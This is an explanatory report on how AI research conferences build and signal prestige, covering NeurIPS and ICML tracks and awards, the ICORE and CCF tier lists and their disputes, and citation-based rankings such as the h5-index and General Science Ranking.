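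Authors complained that the track was too exclusive and biased against technical topics. NeurIPS (2026) attributed part of the imbalance to submissions that merely urged others to adopt the authors' own method, many of which the chairs had desk-rejected, but acknowledged that the reviewers' expertise may also have been too narrow. For 2026, the track recruited reviewers from a pool it shares with the other tracks and tried to bring its standards and acceptance rate closer to theirs. It also gave more weight to how well a paper was argued than to how much discussion it might cause.

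A track's rules can do much to shape a paper. In its official call for position papers, NeurIPS requires the title to state the position and expects authors to be able to sum up their central claim in fewer than three sentences. Authors must explain in up to 250 words why the paper belongs in the track. They must also write the paper largely themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes to the text. The track excludes literature reviews and can reject papers that clearly belong elsewhere, which authors can't then move to another track.

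AAAI has also used tracks to promote a subject. Its 2025 and 2026 conferences had a special track on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want. Researchers can see from such a track that they don't have to present alignment work as a contribution to some other area.

NeurIPS also gives credit and an audience to research that a journal has already judged sound. In 2026 it planned to make reproducibility studies, which check whether earlier results hold up, an official track. According to NeurIPS (2026), authors first need an acceptance from *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* to be eligible. NeurIPS (2026) also selected 88 papers for its journal track, with 64 from that journal, 16 from the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*.

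Workshops can take up new topics more quickly because researchers propose new workshops each year. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals for its 2026 meeting, a slightly smaller share than the main track accepted in 2025. At least two reviewers read each proposal, judging the organisers and speakers as well as the science. The conference organisers also wanted a balance between research areas, so proposals in crowded areas faced more competition. A workshop on a topic shows that the conference organisers found the topic promising, but not that they endorse every paper presented there.

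### Talks, prizes and invited speakers

Orals have become rarer because accepted papers have increased much faster than talks. NeurIPS had 55 orals in 2021, or one for every 42 accepted papers. Paper Copilot's *nips statistics*, an independent count, lists 77 in 2025, or one for every 69. The number of spotlights is less stable. It more than doubled from 326 in 2024 to 683 in 2025, and spotlights became less selective as their share of accepted papers rose from 8% to 13%.

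Chairs choose orals partly by review score. In 2025 orals averaged 4.83 out of 6 and posters 4.25, but Paper Copilot lists at least one oral that averaged only 4.0 and at least one poster that averaged 5.3. Chairs also consider how many people a talk might interest, so an author who wants one has reason to write for readers outside the specialty. Different committees would probably choose different papers, as the 2021 experiment showed.

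*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, describes how ICML's program chairs used reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations to choose 53 candidates for its best paper awards. They included papers from all eight subject areas because standards differ between areas. The chairs then cut the list to 22, looking for lasting value, interest beyond a small group, and a variety of topics. An 11-member committee received these papers without the authors' names. Two members reviewed each paper, then the whole committee discussed the promising ones and consulted outside experts where it was unsure. The committee could have honoured all 22 papers, but chose two winners and five honourable mentions.

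Despite the effort to include every area, the prizes weren't spread evenly. Three of the seven papers, including both winners, are about diffusion models, which generate images or text by gradually removing noise from random data. Neither winner was chosen for setting a benchmark record. One examines the ability of these models to produce the words of a text in any order, which is often considered their main advantage, and shows that on reasoning tasks this flexibility leads them to avoid the hardest and most important choices. The other, a theoretical paper, solves a long-standing problem about how many steps a model needs to produce an accurate sample.

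ICML chose its best position papers differently. The track's two chairs separately ranked all the papers that area chairs had nominated, and their rankings were almost identical. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the winning paper argues that alignment research is producing tools that censors could use. The chairs praised it for challenging the assumption that such research is always beneficial. An award like this encourages authors to criticise their own field.

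At NeurIPS 2025, the program chairs and the datasets track's chairs nominated the award committee, and more senior organisers approved it. The committee chose four best papers and three runners-up (NeurIPS, 2025). One of the best papers came from the datasets track, showing authors that they can win a top prize without submitting to the main track.

Test-of-time awards go to papers about ten years old, so judges can see what influence they have had. For ICML 2026, a program co-chair of the 2016 conference shortlisted eight papers from that year based on citations and reputation, then asked leading researchers about the papers' long-term impact. The winning paper made reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, more stable by running many learners in parallel. The NeurIPS 2025 award went to Faster R-CNN, a 2015 paper on finding objects in images that had been cited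 more than 56,700 times. These awards mostly confirm influence that everyone can already see, and they exclude papers that the conference rejected.

Organisers choose invited speakers without the review that papers go through, and speakers can make criticisms of the field that would be hard to publish in a research paper. Award speakers can do the same. When Ali Rahimi accepted the NeurIPS test-of-time award in 2017, he compared machine learning to alchemy because researchers used many methods without knowing why they worked. His talk started a long argument about rigour. Unlike a track, a talk doesn't give researchers a place to publish the work the speaker calls for.

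### How prestige moved to NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

For several decades the dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which people write down facts and rules and a program reasons with them. IJCAI and AAAI were the main general conferences during that period. Neural network researchers were a minority, and from 1987 they had their own conference, NeurIPS.

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) uses citations to trace the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. Symbolic AI overtook neural networks in the 1960s and stayed ahead until roughly the early 1990s. Neural networks then recovered and, with deep learning, came to dominate the field. The analysis follows ideas and their leading authors, so it doesn't directly measure the standing of conferences. Where the decisive papers appeared can help show that standing.

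The best-known turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in the ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. The network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. They published the work at NeurIPS, and ICLR held its first meeting five months later. In 2017 NeurIPS published the paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

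NeurIPS hadn't consistently backed neural networks before they succeeded. By the 2000s, many people at machine learning conferences preferred methods with firmer mathematical foundations, such as support vector machines, which separate two groups of data by the widest possible gap. But NeurIPS remained a natural venue for neural-network papers, and it later gained from having published them.

The timing fits this account. AAAI and IJCAI did well in Freyne and colleagues' citation scores, which predate deep learning. ICLR didn't exist then and started with no prestige, yet within a few years it ranked with NeurIPS and ICML. Good papers evidently raised its standing, though the conference may also have helped the papers. AAAI lost its lead in prestige while continuing to grow.

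### What the most cited papers claim as merits

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) examines what authors at ICML and NeurIPS present as the merits of their own work. The researchers read 100 highly cited papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 line by line and marked each merit claimed. They also recorded why the authors had chosen each project and whether each paper mentioned possible harm.

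"The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research" (2022) examined 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, and identified 59 values in them. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation (whether a method also works on new data or tasks) in 89%, and novelty in 77%. Only 15% of the papers explained how the project related to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible negative effects.

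These numbers show what successful authors wrote, but not that the conferences made them write it. The study selected papers that readers had cited heavily, and it had no comparison group of rejected or little-cited papers. Some of the values are also desirable in any technical paper, since a method that doesn't work is of little use to society. The low figures are more informative, because authors could have mentioned a social need or a risk in a sentence or two and usually didn't.

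NeurIPS has since done more to make authors consider harm. It expects them to describe foreseeable effects on society in their checklist or in the paper, and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. But reviewers still measure importance mainly within the field. The highest score, 6, is for a technically flawless paper with "groundbreaking impact on one or more areas of AI", and a 5 also requires value to some part of AI. Ethical problems can lower a score, but usefulness to people outside the field doesn't appear in either definition. The Use-Inspired type partly corrects this.

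### Whether acceptance makes a paper influential

Accepted papers at the leading conferences get many citations, but this could be because the committees pick good papers or because acceptance brings them readers. One way to separate these explanations is to compare accepted and rejected papers of equal quality, which exist because decisions about borderline papers are partly luck. ICLR's public reviews make such papers easier to find, although two papers with the same scores can still differ in ways that the area chair noticed.

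The NeurIPS experiments with two committees came close to allowing a comparison of similar accepted and rejected papers, but the conference generally accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, so there was no matching group of rejected papers to follow. Reviewers' scores barely predicted citations among the papers accepted in 2014, so acceptance seems to be only a rough indicator of future influence. This doesn't show that acceptance itself makes a paper more influential.

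Political science offers better causal evidence about meetings. In 2012 a hurricane forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual conference at the last minute, after it had chosen the papers. De Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the cancellation to estimate that presenting a paper raised its chance of being cited within four years by about five percentage points. This shows that a conference can bring a paper readers it wouldn't otherwise have had, though the effect may be different in AI, where authors usually post papers online before the conference and acceptance itself counts as publication.

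Conferences have rejected some of the most influential papers in AI. In 2013 ICLR rejected the first word2vec paper from its conference track, and the paper appeared at the workshop instead. Word2vec represents words as lists of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. It soon became a standard tool. NeurIPS accepted a follow-up paper later that year and gave it the test-of-time award in 2023. In 2014 NeurIPS rejected Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's paper on knowledge distillation, a way to train a small model to imitate a large one. They presented it at a workshop, and AI companies now use the technique widely.

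Other influential work never went through a conference. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in 2019 with a report on its own website. A year later, its researchers posted a paper on arXiv about how language models improve with more data and computing power. The paper guided how laboratories built much larger models. In October 2026, the company released 722 mathematics manuscripts without first sending them to a conference or journal.

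These cases show that a paper can become influential without a conference's approval, but they are weak evidence of what rejection does to an ordinary paper. People remember them because the work succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of good papers that were forgotten after being rejected. The authors also worked at Google and OpenAI, so they had colleagues ready to use their methods and a public that paid attention to whatever they released. An unknown doctoral student has neither, so acceptance probably helps the student's paper more.

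## How expert committees sort conferences into tiers

Acceptance helps an unknown student only if the people reading their CV know how good the conference is. People outside the specialty often don't, so they look it up in a tier list, where a committee of academics has graded each conference. The two most used lists are ICORE, which societies from Australasia, Italy and Spain run together, and the China Computer Federation (CCF) list. Both now give their top grade to NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI, but CCF took years longer to recognise ICLR, and the lists disagree about IJCAI.

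### How ICORE grades a conference

The Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia (CORE) started the list. In December 2023 it signed an agreement to share the governance and cost with two Italian societies, GII and GRIN, and a Spanish one, SCIE. The list is now called ICORE, short for "International CORE". Its management committee has members from all four societies, and separate committees for each area of computing grade the conferences.

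Grades change in rounds, about every three years. Any qualified academic can ask ICORE to add a conference or change its grade, and ICORE estimates that a submission takes a couple of days to prepare. To qualify, a conference must have met at least three times and published at least ten full papers at each of its last three meetings. Its reviewers must read whole papers, not just abstracts. It also needs five years of papers in DBLP, the open bibliography of computer science, and in Scopus, a commercial citation database. A conference less than five years old can at most get the label "New". The grade covers only full papers in the main track, so a workshop paper at an A* conference doesn't count as A*.

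ICORE also reviews some conferences that nobody has asked it to regrade, and their grades can depend on whether someone volunteers two days of work to submit data. ICORE listed these conferences in its *2026 Submission Round*, which took submissions from 1 May to 12 June 2025, and asked people who cared about them to make sure somebody submitted the data. According to ICORE's *2026 Rankings Updates*, there were 34 of these conferences, and nobody submitted anything for six of them. ICORE lowered four of the six from A to B "based on limited data" and left the other two at A.

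The committees consider several indicators, including acceptance rates, the people involved in the conference and, according to CORE, citations. For example, a 2023 submission to CORE for a conference on process mining, which reconstructs how organisations work from their computer records, includes a chart of the program committee's h-indices. A person's h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* of their papers have at least *h* citations each. Another report lists where established members of the committee publish. Of the 40 people it covers, 31 had published at the conference, with 104 papers between them.

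It is a good sign when leading researchers send their own work to a conference, since they could publish elsewhere. But this measure is partly circular. Conferences recruit reviewers from their past authors, so many committee members are likely to have published there.

For the 2026 edition, 69 academics served on committees for ten areas, including separate committees for artificial intelligence and machine learning. A committee doesn't have to grant what a submission asks for. ICORE's *International Conference on Operations Research and Enterprise Systems* page, for example, has the note "Request B, but assessed as C". A committee may also review conferences that a submission uses for comparison. ICORE's *Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science* page records that this happened to that conference in 2021, and that it kept its A. Such comparisons may explain why the 72 submissions in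 CORE's *2018 Conference Rankings* involved 129 conferences. ICORE posts the data and a summary of the decision on each reviewed conference's page.

ICORE defines A as "excellent", B as "good to very good" and C as meeting the minimum standard for the list. A* is for flagship conferences, the leading conferences of a discipline. ICORE's formula is "A* = A + flagship", so an A* conference doesn't necessarily have more citations than an A conference. ICORE labels most conferences hosted by one country or a small group of countries "National/Regional", which means only that they are weaker than A, and doesn't choose between B and C for them.

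### How CCF grades a conference

CCF divides computing into fields and sorts the conferences and journals in each into three classes. Class A is for the very few top venues in the world, B for well-known venues of a high standard, and C for other venues that researchers internationally regard as important. CCF has no grade above A, so its A is closer to ICORE's A* than to ICORE's A. Like ICORE, CCF counts only full papers and leaves out workshops, short papers and demonstrations.

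CCF's academic working committee manages the revisions. According to CCF, the revision that began in December 2014 started with the committee collecting nominations and CCF's specialist groups putting forward their priorities. Experts in each field then studied the data and made recommendations. On 21 December 2015, a final panel voted by secret ballot. It kept every venue already in class A and added ten conferences, including NeurIPS and ACL, the main conference on language processing. NeurIPS entered class A three years after publishing the neural network that won the ImageNet contest.

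The next editions appeared in 2019 and March 2023. CCF started work on the 2023 edition in January 2021, so that revision took more than two years. Small corrections are quicker. According to CCF's *中国计算机学会推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录部分期刊、会议更名通知* (2024), a notice of changed names, the committee approved four of seven requests within two months of asking for them, but it didn't regrade anything.

A newer edition was in use by 2026. The table takes its grades from *CCF评级AI方向整理*, a copy of the AI part of the list, and compares them with the 2019 grades reported in 新智元's *2019版CCF推荐国际学术会议和期刊目录发布*.

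| Conference | ICORE 2026 | CCF 2019 | CCF now |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A* | A | A |
| ICML | A* | A | A |
| ICLR | A* | Not listed | A |
| AAAI | A* | A | A |
| IJCAI | A* | A | B |

### Why the lists disagreed about ICLR and IJCAI

CORE graded ICLR A* in its 2021 edition, eight years after the conference first met. Under ICORE's current rules, CORE couldn't have given ICLR an ordinary grade before 2018, because the conference was less than five years old. CCF still left ICLR out in March 2023, then added it directly to class A in the newer edition.

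CCF's procedure probably explains much of this delay. For the 2019 edition, CCF decided to make only small adjustments and keep venues in their existing classes, according to 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet. Users of the question-and-answer site Zhihu were already asking for ICLR to enter in class A and for AAAI and IJCAI to drop to class B. Chinese experts in general did not think poorly of ICLR. The 中国人工智能学会 (Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence), which publishes a rival list, had put it in class A by 2024.

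ICLR replaced IJCAI in CCF's class A. The class had seven AI conferences in 2019 and has seven now, with the other six unchanged, so CCF may limit the number of places in each field. If so, a conference can lose its grade because another has improved. ICORE still gives IJCAI an A*, as MyHuiban's *IJCAI 2026* page shows, so a paper at IJCAI 2026 is top-tier on ICORE's list but second-tier on CCF's. ICORE's definition of A* favours long-established general conferences like IJCAI, even those that have lost prestige.

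National lists also disagree about conferences just below the top. AISTATS, which covers artificial intelligence and statistics, is only a C on CCF's list, but Finland's official list had it at level 2 of 3 in 2026. Someone asked for it to be raised to level 3 and called it "a huge injustice" that ICLR was still at level 1, according to the minutes of Julkaisufoorumi (2026), the body that runs the Finnish list.

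### The dispute over formal proof

ICORE's 2026 edition angered researchers in interactive theorem proving, who write mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check. ICORE lowered one of their two specialist conferences, Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP), from A to B. It gave a B to the other, Certified Programs and Proofs (CPP), which it hadn't graded before. Srinivas (2026) started a discussion of the grades, titled *Core Rankings 2026*, on a forum for users of Lean, a popular program for checking proofs.

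Srinivas argued that a B rating misrepresents the field's two leading conferences. In the study of algorithms, a B usually means a conference that accepts papers with very small advances, which hiring committees ignore. Young researchers could therefore lose jobs and travel money for publishing where the experts in their subject read.

Another participant, Assia Mahboubi, shared the written feedback in which the committee gave its reasons. Mahboubi took it to mean that the committee cared about the h-indices of authors and program committee members, not about how good people thought the papers were. The committee had noticed that even leading researchers in the area have low h-indices, which it attributed to the area being "somewhat closed". Niels van der Weide reported that the committee's feedback on FoSSaCS, a conference on the foundations of software, treated an h-index of 25 as the standard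 for a top program committee member.

Srinivas rejected the word "closed" because people come to the field from programming languages, automated verification and, increasingly, mathematics. Johan Commelin added that mathematicians can have extremely low h-indices, so their arrival lowers the average. This is a strong objection to a fixed threshold, since a researcher who has written 24 papers can't have an h-index of 25, even if each paper has thousands of citations. A threshold also depends on the database. CORE warns that h-indices are about 30% lower in Scopus than in Google Scholar, so 25 in Scopus corresponds to about 36 in Google Scholar.

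The critics also objected to the membership of the theory of computation committee, which graded both conferences. Srinivas counted three of its six members as specialists in algorithms and complexity. Marcin Pilipczuk thought four worked on graph theory and related algorithms. Srinivas then reviewed the committee's changes and found that at least seven conferences on logic, verification and formal proof had fallen from A to B, while none had risen. Two algorithms conferences had gone up from A to A*.

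This pattern suggests, but doesn't prove, that the committee favoured its own subject. The committee also lowered two smaller algorithms conferences from A to B. Researchers in algorithms may have higher h-indices, in which case a committee of logicians using the same threshold would have given similar grades. ICORE reserves A for excellent conferences, so being the main conference of a specialty isn't enough. If it were, any group could earn an A by founding its own conference.

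If researchers in a small area have low h-indices because few people outside it cite them, as the committee itself explained, then h-indices are a poor measure of the quality of their work. An expert committee should be able to correct for this. Judging by the feedback that the participants discussed, this one noticed the problem and lowered the grade anyway, which was the weakest step in its assessment.

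### Why another small conference rose

In the same edition, ICORE gave an A to UMAP, a conference on user modelling and personalisation that MyHuiban's *UMAP 2025* page had listed as a B. UMAP typically attracts only about 200 people (Boratto, 2026, *Call for Bids*), so a conference doesn't have to be large to get an A.

UMAP's ties to bigger fields may have helped. *ACM UMAP conference now A-ranked*, an article on a website for researchers in recommender systems (programs that suggest products, films or news), notes that UMAP brings together AI and human–computer interaction and shares many participants with the main conference on recommender systems. ICORE had raised that conference to A a few years earlier. Researchers who also publish in large, heavily cited fields tend to have higher h-indices than those who publish mainly on formal proof, and higher h-indices count in favour of every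 conference these researchers help to run. This is only a likely explanation, because a different committee may have judged UMAP and weighed the evidence differently.

A new grade can also change the evidence used to decide the next one. UMAP's organisers put "ICORE Rank A Conference" in the title of their call for hosts within weeks of the new edition. If the grade attracts more and better submissions, UMAP can reject more papers and will probably collect more citations, both of which will help it keep its A. A conference that falls to B may lose submissions.

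### Acceptance rates and self-selection

Acceptance rates are a poor way to compare conferences because they depend on who submits. Suppose a small conference receives 100 papers and accepts the best 50, for an acceptance rate of 50%. A better-known conference receives 100 papers of the same quality plus 150 weak ones, and also accepts the best 50. Its acceptance rate is 20%, although the papers it accepts are no better.

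Srinivas suspected that acceptance rates had counted against ITP and CPP, although the feedback participants discussed was mainly about h-indices. A high acceptance rate in formal proof is compatible with a high standard, because authors are likely to screen their own work before submitting it. A computer has checked the proofs by then, and the small community knows what its conferences expect.

Organisers can also lower the acceptance rate without changing the quality of what they publish, by advertising more widely or by counting withdrawn papers as submissions, as ICLR did in 2026. Even without such choices, rejection rates are only a rough guide to citations, as Freyne and colleagues found. Acceptance rates are useful mainly for spotting conferences that accept nearly everything.

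### Slow revision and small specialties

Both lists are slow to reflect changes in a field as fast-moving as AI. ICORE normally needs several years of data before it can grade a new conference, which may then have to wait up to three years for the next round. CCF has taken three or four years between recent editions and has been reluctant to move venues down. Some delay is useful, because if grades changed every year, authors would lose out when a conference was downgraded after they submitted. But ICLR was one of the three leading machine learning conferences for years while CCF didn't list it, so researchers whose employers relied on the list got no credit for publishing there.

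Small specialties face a different risk, because one decision can affect everything they publish. *Venue Rankings*, a page on the same recommender-systems website, reports that CORE removed several digital libraries conferences in 2020, including the leading one, JCDL. Researchers in the field had few obvious alternatives, unlike those in computer vision, who can choose between several highly graded conferences. Small communities also have fewer people to prepare a submission or serve on a committee.

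Committee members who are both expert and neutral are hard to find. People who publish at ITP know its papers best, but they benefit if its grade rises. People from other areas have less to gain but may not understand how the field works. ICORE could ask specialists for written opinions and leave the vote to others, much as ICML's award committee consults outside experts.

The organisations behind the lists also have their own interests. In March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule that tied submissions to US sanctions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that two days later CCF, which grades NeurIPS, called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers or review for it. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that NeurIPS then corrected the rule, which had referred to broader restrictions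 than NeurIPS was legally required to follow. CCF had good reason to object, but a society that campaigns for its country's researchers isn't a purely neutral judge of the conferences they attend.

### Why not use a formula?

A formula would remove some of these problems. It could be recalculated every year, apply the same criteria to every conference and need no volunteers. Google Scholar's h5-index, for example, ranks venues by how many well-cited papers they have published in the last five years.

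But people still design the formula, and their choices affect the grades. Before joining CORE, the Italian and Spanish societies used an algorithm to combine three existing rankings into one. GII-GRIN-SCIE report that in 2014 they raised the thresholds for two citation indexes to enlarge the third tier, changed some of the rules for combining grades after colleagues commented, and merged duplicate conference records. One of the three rankings was CORE's, so the algorithm partly depended on expert committees.

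Experts can also take account of things that a citation count misses, for example that mathematicians cite less than machine learning researchers, that a conference has recently changed its scope, or that a database has lost half of the conference's papers. Until 2024, ICORE couldn't collect citation data for most conferences that publish their papers in journals, so a citation formula couldn't have ranked them. The case for a committee depends on its using this knowledge, because a committee that applies the same h-index threshold to every specialty is itself using a crude formula.

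Committees can at least explain their decisions. Researchers in formal proof could see why ITP had fallen in the rankings, identify a claim about their field that they thought was false, and ask their conferences' organisers to contest it. ICORE's next regular round should open around 2028.

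## How citation-based rankings of conferences are computed

A citation-based ranking uses a formula instead of a committee's judgment, and the choice of formula largely determines which conference comes first. NeurIPS leads the five main AI conferences on Google Scholar's h5-index, the best-known measure, but ICLR is far ahead of NeurIPS on average citations per paper. The h5-index rises as a conference publishes more papers, while an average depends heavily on a few famous papers. Researchers in some fields also cite far more than those in others, and neither measure corrects for this.

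### The h5-index and h5-median

Google Scholar defines a venue's h5-index as the largest number *h* such that *h* of its papers from the last five complete calendar years have at least *h* citations each. Those *h* papers are the venue's h5-core, and the h5-median is their median number of citations.

Suppose a small venue published eight papers in five years, with 40, 22, 15, 9, 6, 5, 2 and 0 citations. Six papers have at least 5 citations, but only five have at least 6, so the h5-index is 5. The h5-median is 15. If the top paper had 4,000 citations instead of 40, neither number would change. But if the paper with 5 citations received one more, six papers would have at least 6 citations. The h5-index would rise to 6, and the h5-median would fall to 12 because the core would include another paper with few citations.

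Google's 2025 edition covers papers from 2020 to 2024 and the citations it had indexed by July 2025. Google leaves out venues with fewer than 100 papers in the five years. West's *Top 10 Most Coveted Academic Conferences in the World Revealed* reports the values for the leading conferences, which don't include IJCAI. The table compares them with an undated list from Paper Copilot, which seems to come from the previous edition. CVPR is the main conference on computer vision.

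| Conference | h5-index, 2025 edition | h5-median, 2025 edition | h5-index, older list |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 450 | 702 | 440 |
| NeurIPS | 371 | 637 | 337 |
| ICLR | 362 | 652 | 304 |
| ICML | 272 | 471 | 268 |
| AAAI | 232 | Not reported | 220 |
| IJCAI | Not reported | Not reported | 136 |

These values mostly reflect papers the conferences published several years ago. NeurIPS meets in December, so its 2024 papers had only about seven months after the meeting to collect citations, while its 2020 papers had more than four years.

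CVPR advertises that it came second among all publications in the 2025 edition, ahead of *Science* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. In 2019 it was tenth, and Synced (2019) listed NeurIPS at 27th, ICLR at 42nd and ICML at 59th. AI conferences now publish many more papers than they did then, and many more authors cite them. CVPR's position doesn't show that a typical vision paper matters more than a typical clinical trial.

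### Why large conferences score higher

Publishing another paper can raise a venue's h5-index but can't lower it, because papers that nobody cites don't count against the venue. A simple model shows how much size helps. Suppose a venue publishes *N* papers, and the share with at least *c* citations is *k* × *c*^(−*a*), where *k* and *a* are constants. The larger *a* is, the faster highly cited papers become rare. The number of papers with at least *h* citations is *N* × *k* × *h*^(−*a*), and the h5-index is the point where this number equals *h*:

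*N* × *k* × *h*^(−*a*) = *h*, so *h* = (*kN*)^(1/(*a* + 1))

Venues with equally good papers have the same *k* and *a*, so their h5-indices grow as *N*^(1/(*a* + 1)). With *a* = 2, a venue with ten times as many papers has an h5-index 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times as high. For example, if 50 of a venue's 1,000 papers have at least 50 citations, its h5-index is 50. A venue with 10,000 equally good papers would have an h5-index of 107.

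The vision conferences ICCV and ECCV meet in odd and even years respectively, so a five-year window always contains three meetings of one and two of the other. ICCV led by 291 to 206 in Paper Copilot's older list, which probably covers 2019 to 2023 and therefore three ICCVs. ECCV leads by 262 to 256 in the 2025 edition, which covers three ECCVs. The extra meeting probably explains much of this change, because the quality of the papers is unlikely to have shifted that much in a year.

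Size is probably a greater advantage in AI than *a* = 2 implies. In *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?*, Ma, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected citations to 60,406 main-track papers from seven conferences, published from 2014 to 2024. ACL, EMNLP and NAACL are language-processing conferences.

| Conference | Papers | Average citations | h-index per 100 papers | Papers with 1,000 or more citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
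| ICLR | 7,691 | 230 | 6.42 | 2.94% |
| NAACL | 2,540 | 163 | 7.36 | 0.75% |
| NeurIPS | 18,701 | 127 | 3.02 | 1.51% |
| ACL | 4,965 | 98 | 6.02 | 1.09% |
| EMNLP | 7,106 | 81 | 4.00 | 0.73% |
| AAAI | 12,786 | 56 | 2.46 | 0.48% |
| IJCAI | 6,617 | 37 | 2.96 | 0.17% |

At ICLR, 26.9% of papers had more than 100 citations and 2.94% had at least 1,000, so raising the threshold tenfold leaves about a ninth of the papers. If the share of papers above a threshold of *c* citations is proportional to *c*^(−*a*), then *a* is close to 1 for ICLR. The same calculation gives about 1.3 for ACL. When *a* = 1, a conference with ten times as many papers and the same citation distribution would have an h5-index 3.2 times as high.

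Size explains only part of the gap between conferences. NeurIPS published 2.8 times as many papers as IJCAI, which by itself would make its h-index 1.4 times as high with *a* = 2, or 1.7 times with *a* = 1. The actual h-index was 564 for NeurIPS and 196 for IJCAI, a ratio of 2.9. The rest of the gap is due to NeurIPS papers getting more citations.

Ma and colleagues tried to remove the effect of size by dividing each conference's h-index by its number of papers. This over-corrects, because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers. The resulting ranking puts NAACL, the smallest conference, first, and places NeurIPS and IJCAI almost level, although the average NeurIPS paper has more than three times as many citations as the average IJCAI paper. Dividing by the square root of the number of papers, which fits *a* = 1, would put ICLR first and NAACL fourth, behind ACL and NeurIPS.

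### Averages, medians and famous papers

An average doesn't rise just because a conference is large, but a few heavily cited papers can distort it. The average ICLR paper in Ma and colleagues' data has 230 citations, while the median is 35. NAACL has a higher average than ACL (163 citations to 98) but a lower median (26 to 32). One likely reason is that NAACL published in 2019 the paper on BERT, an early language model that thousands of researchers built on. *CV+ML Paper Atlas*, a website that compares vision and machine learning conferences, reports medians alongside totals and averages because of this kind of distortion.

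Citations are spread very unequally among papers at all seven conferences. NeurIPS had 283 papers with at least 1,000 citations each. These were 1.5% of its papers but must account for at least 12% of its citations. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if every paper has the same number of citations and close to 1 if a few papers have nearly all of them. Ma and colleagues found values between 0.6 and 0.8 in most years. An employer can therefore learn little about one candidate's paper from a conference's average or h5-index, since that paper may have only a handful of citations.

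The median is a better guide to a typical paper, but it doesn't reflect how good the best papers are. A conference would have the same median if it had never published the transformer paper. The share of papers with at least 1,000 citations is more useful for finding where breakthroughs appear. ICLR's share is about twice that of NeurIPS and 17 times that of IJCAI.

Ma and colleagues also tried to measure whether growth dilutes a conference's influence. They divided the yearly growth factor of its citations by that of its papers, so a value below 1 means citations are growing more slowly than papers. They report that this measure declined at all seven conferences. But they also report a value of −5.0 for IJCAI in 2016, and dividing one positive number by another can't give a negative result. At least some of their values must come from a different formula, which makes the decline hard to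 interpret.

### Comparing fields

Even a perfect correction for size wouldn't make fields comparable. SIGCOMM, a leading computer networking conference, has an h5-index of 59 in Paper Copilot's list. WACV, one of the less prestigious vision conferences, has 109, because there are many more vision papers to cite the work it publishes. Luo (2025) considers citations too hard to compare between areas, so *ICLR Points* compares the effort needed to produce a publication instead.

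Field-weighted citation impact (FWCI), the usual correction for differences in citation rates, divides a paper's citations by the average for papers of the same field, year and type. A mathematics paper with 6 citations scores 2 if similar papers average 3, while a machine learning paper with 30 citations scores 1 if similar papers average 30. A venue's FWCI is normally the average over its papers, so very highly cited papers can still distort it.

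The result also depends on how a database divides papers into fields. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, compared 106,622 papers from 13 conferences and found that computer vision had the greatest citation impact of five subfields. An ordinary vision paper will therefore tend to look above average in a database that treats AI as one field, but not in one that treats vision as a separate field.

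### General Science Ranking

Yu (2026), in *General Science Ranking (GSR)*, uses FWCI to put conferences and journals on one scale. Yu proposed GSR after the Chinese Academy of Sciences stopped updating its influential journal ranking, which didn't cover conferences. GSR takes its data from two open databases, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, and covers 103 computer science conferences, 397 computer science journals and 500 medical journals. Its formula is:

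score = 0.35 × FWCI + 0.35 × IF2 + 0.15 × log(1 + h5) + 0.15 × log(1 + *g*)

IF2 is the two-year impact factor, h5 is the h5-index, and *g* is the yearly growth rate of the venue's citations, or zero if they are falling. A venue loses a fifth of its score if more than 30% of its citations are self-citations. The 50 highest-scoring venues form the top tier, the next 50 the second, the next 100 the third, and the rest the fourth.

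NeurIPS ranks first in computer science with 54.9 points, followed by ICCV (50.5), ICLR (41.9), CVPR (40.2), ACL (35.1) and ICML (34.9). The highest-ranked journal is tenth, with 22.9 points. Conferences make up half of the top tier. A venue's size barely affects its score, because the formula uses the logarithm of the h5-index, and that term adds only about one point to NeurIPS's score. SOSP, a small conference on operating systems, ranks 11th despite an h5-index of 27.

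The biggest problem is that GSR doesn't adjust conference scores for differences between fields. The databases had no FWCI values for conference papers, so Yu estimated them from IF2. For nearly all the conferences in the top 20, the estimate is 0.21 times IF2, so the formula counts the same number twice. Fourteen of the 43 conferences in CCF's class A end up in GSR's lowest tier. Yu attributes this to low citation rates in areas such as formal methods and theory, which FWCI is supposed to correct for.

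The comparison with journals is unreliable too. For journals, IF2 counts one year of citations to papers from the previous two years. The databases lacked yearly citation counts for conferences, so Yu took 75% of all the citations that recent conference papers had received. The 75% is the share of its citations that a typical journal paper had gained in the past two years, so conferences get about twice as long as journals to collect citations.

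The data for NeurIPS also look wrong. Its IF2 of 166 implies that papers one or two years old averaged 221 citations, but Ma and colleagues found an average of 127 for NeurIPS papers up to eleven years old. GSR gives NeurIPS an h5-index of 193, compared with Google's 371 for the same years. Perhaps the databases supplied only some of the papers, including a disproportionate number of famous ones. The published scores don't follow from the published formula either. The formula would give NeurIPS 70.9 points, whereas weights of 0.35 for FWCI and 0.25 each for IF2 and the h5-index reproduce its published score.

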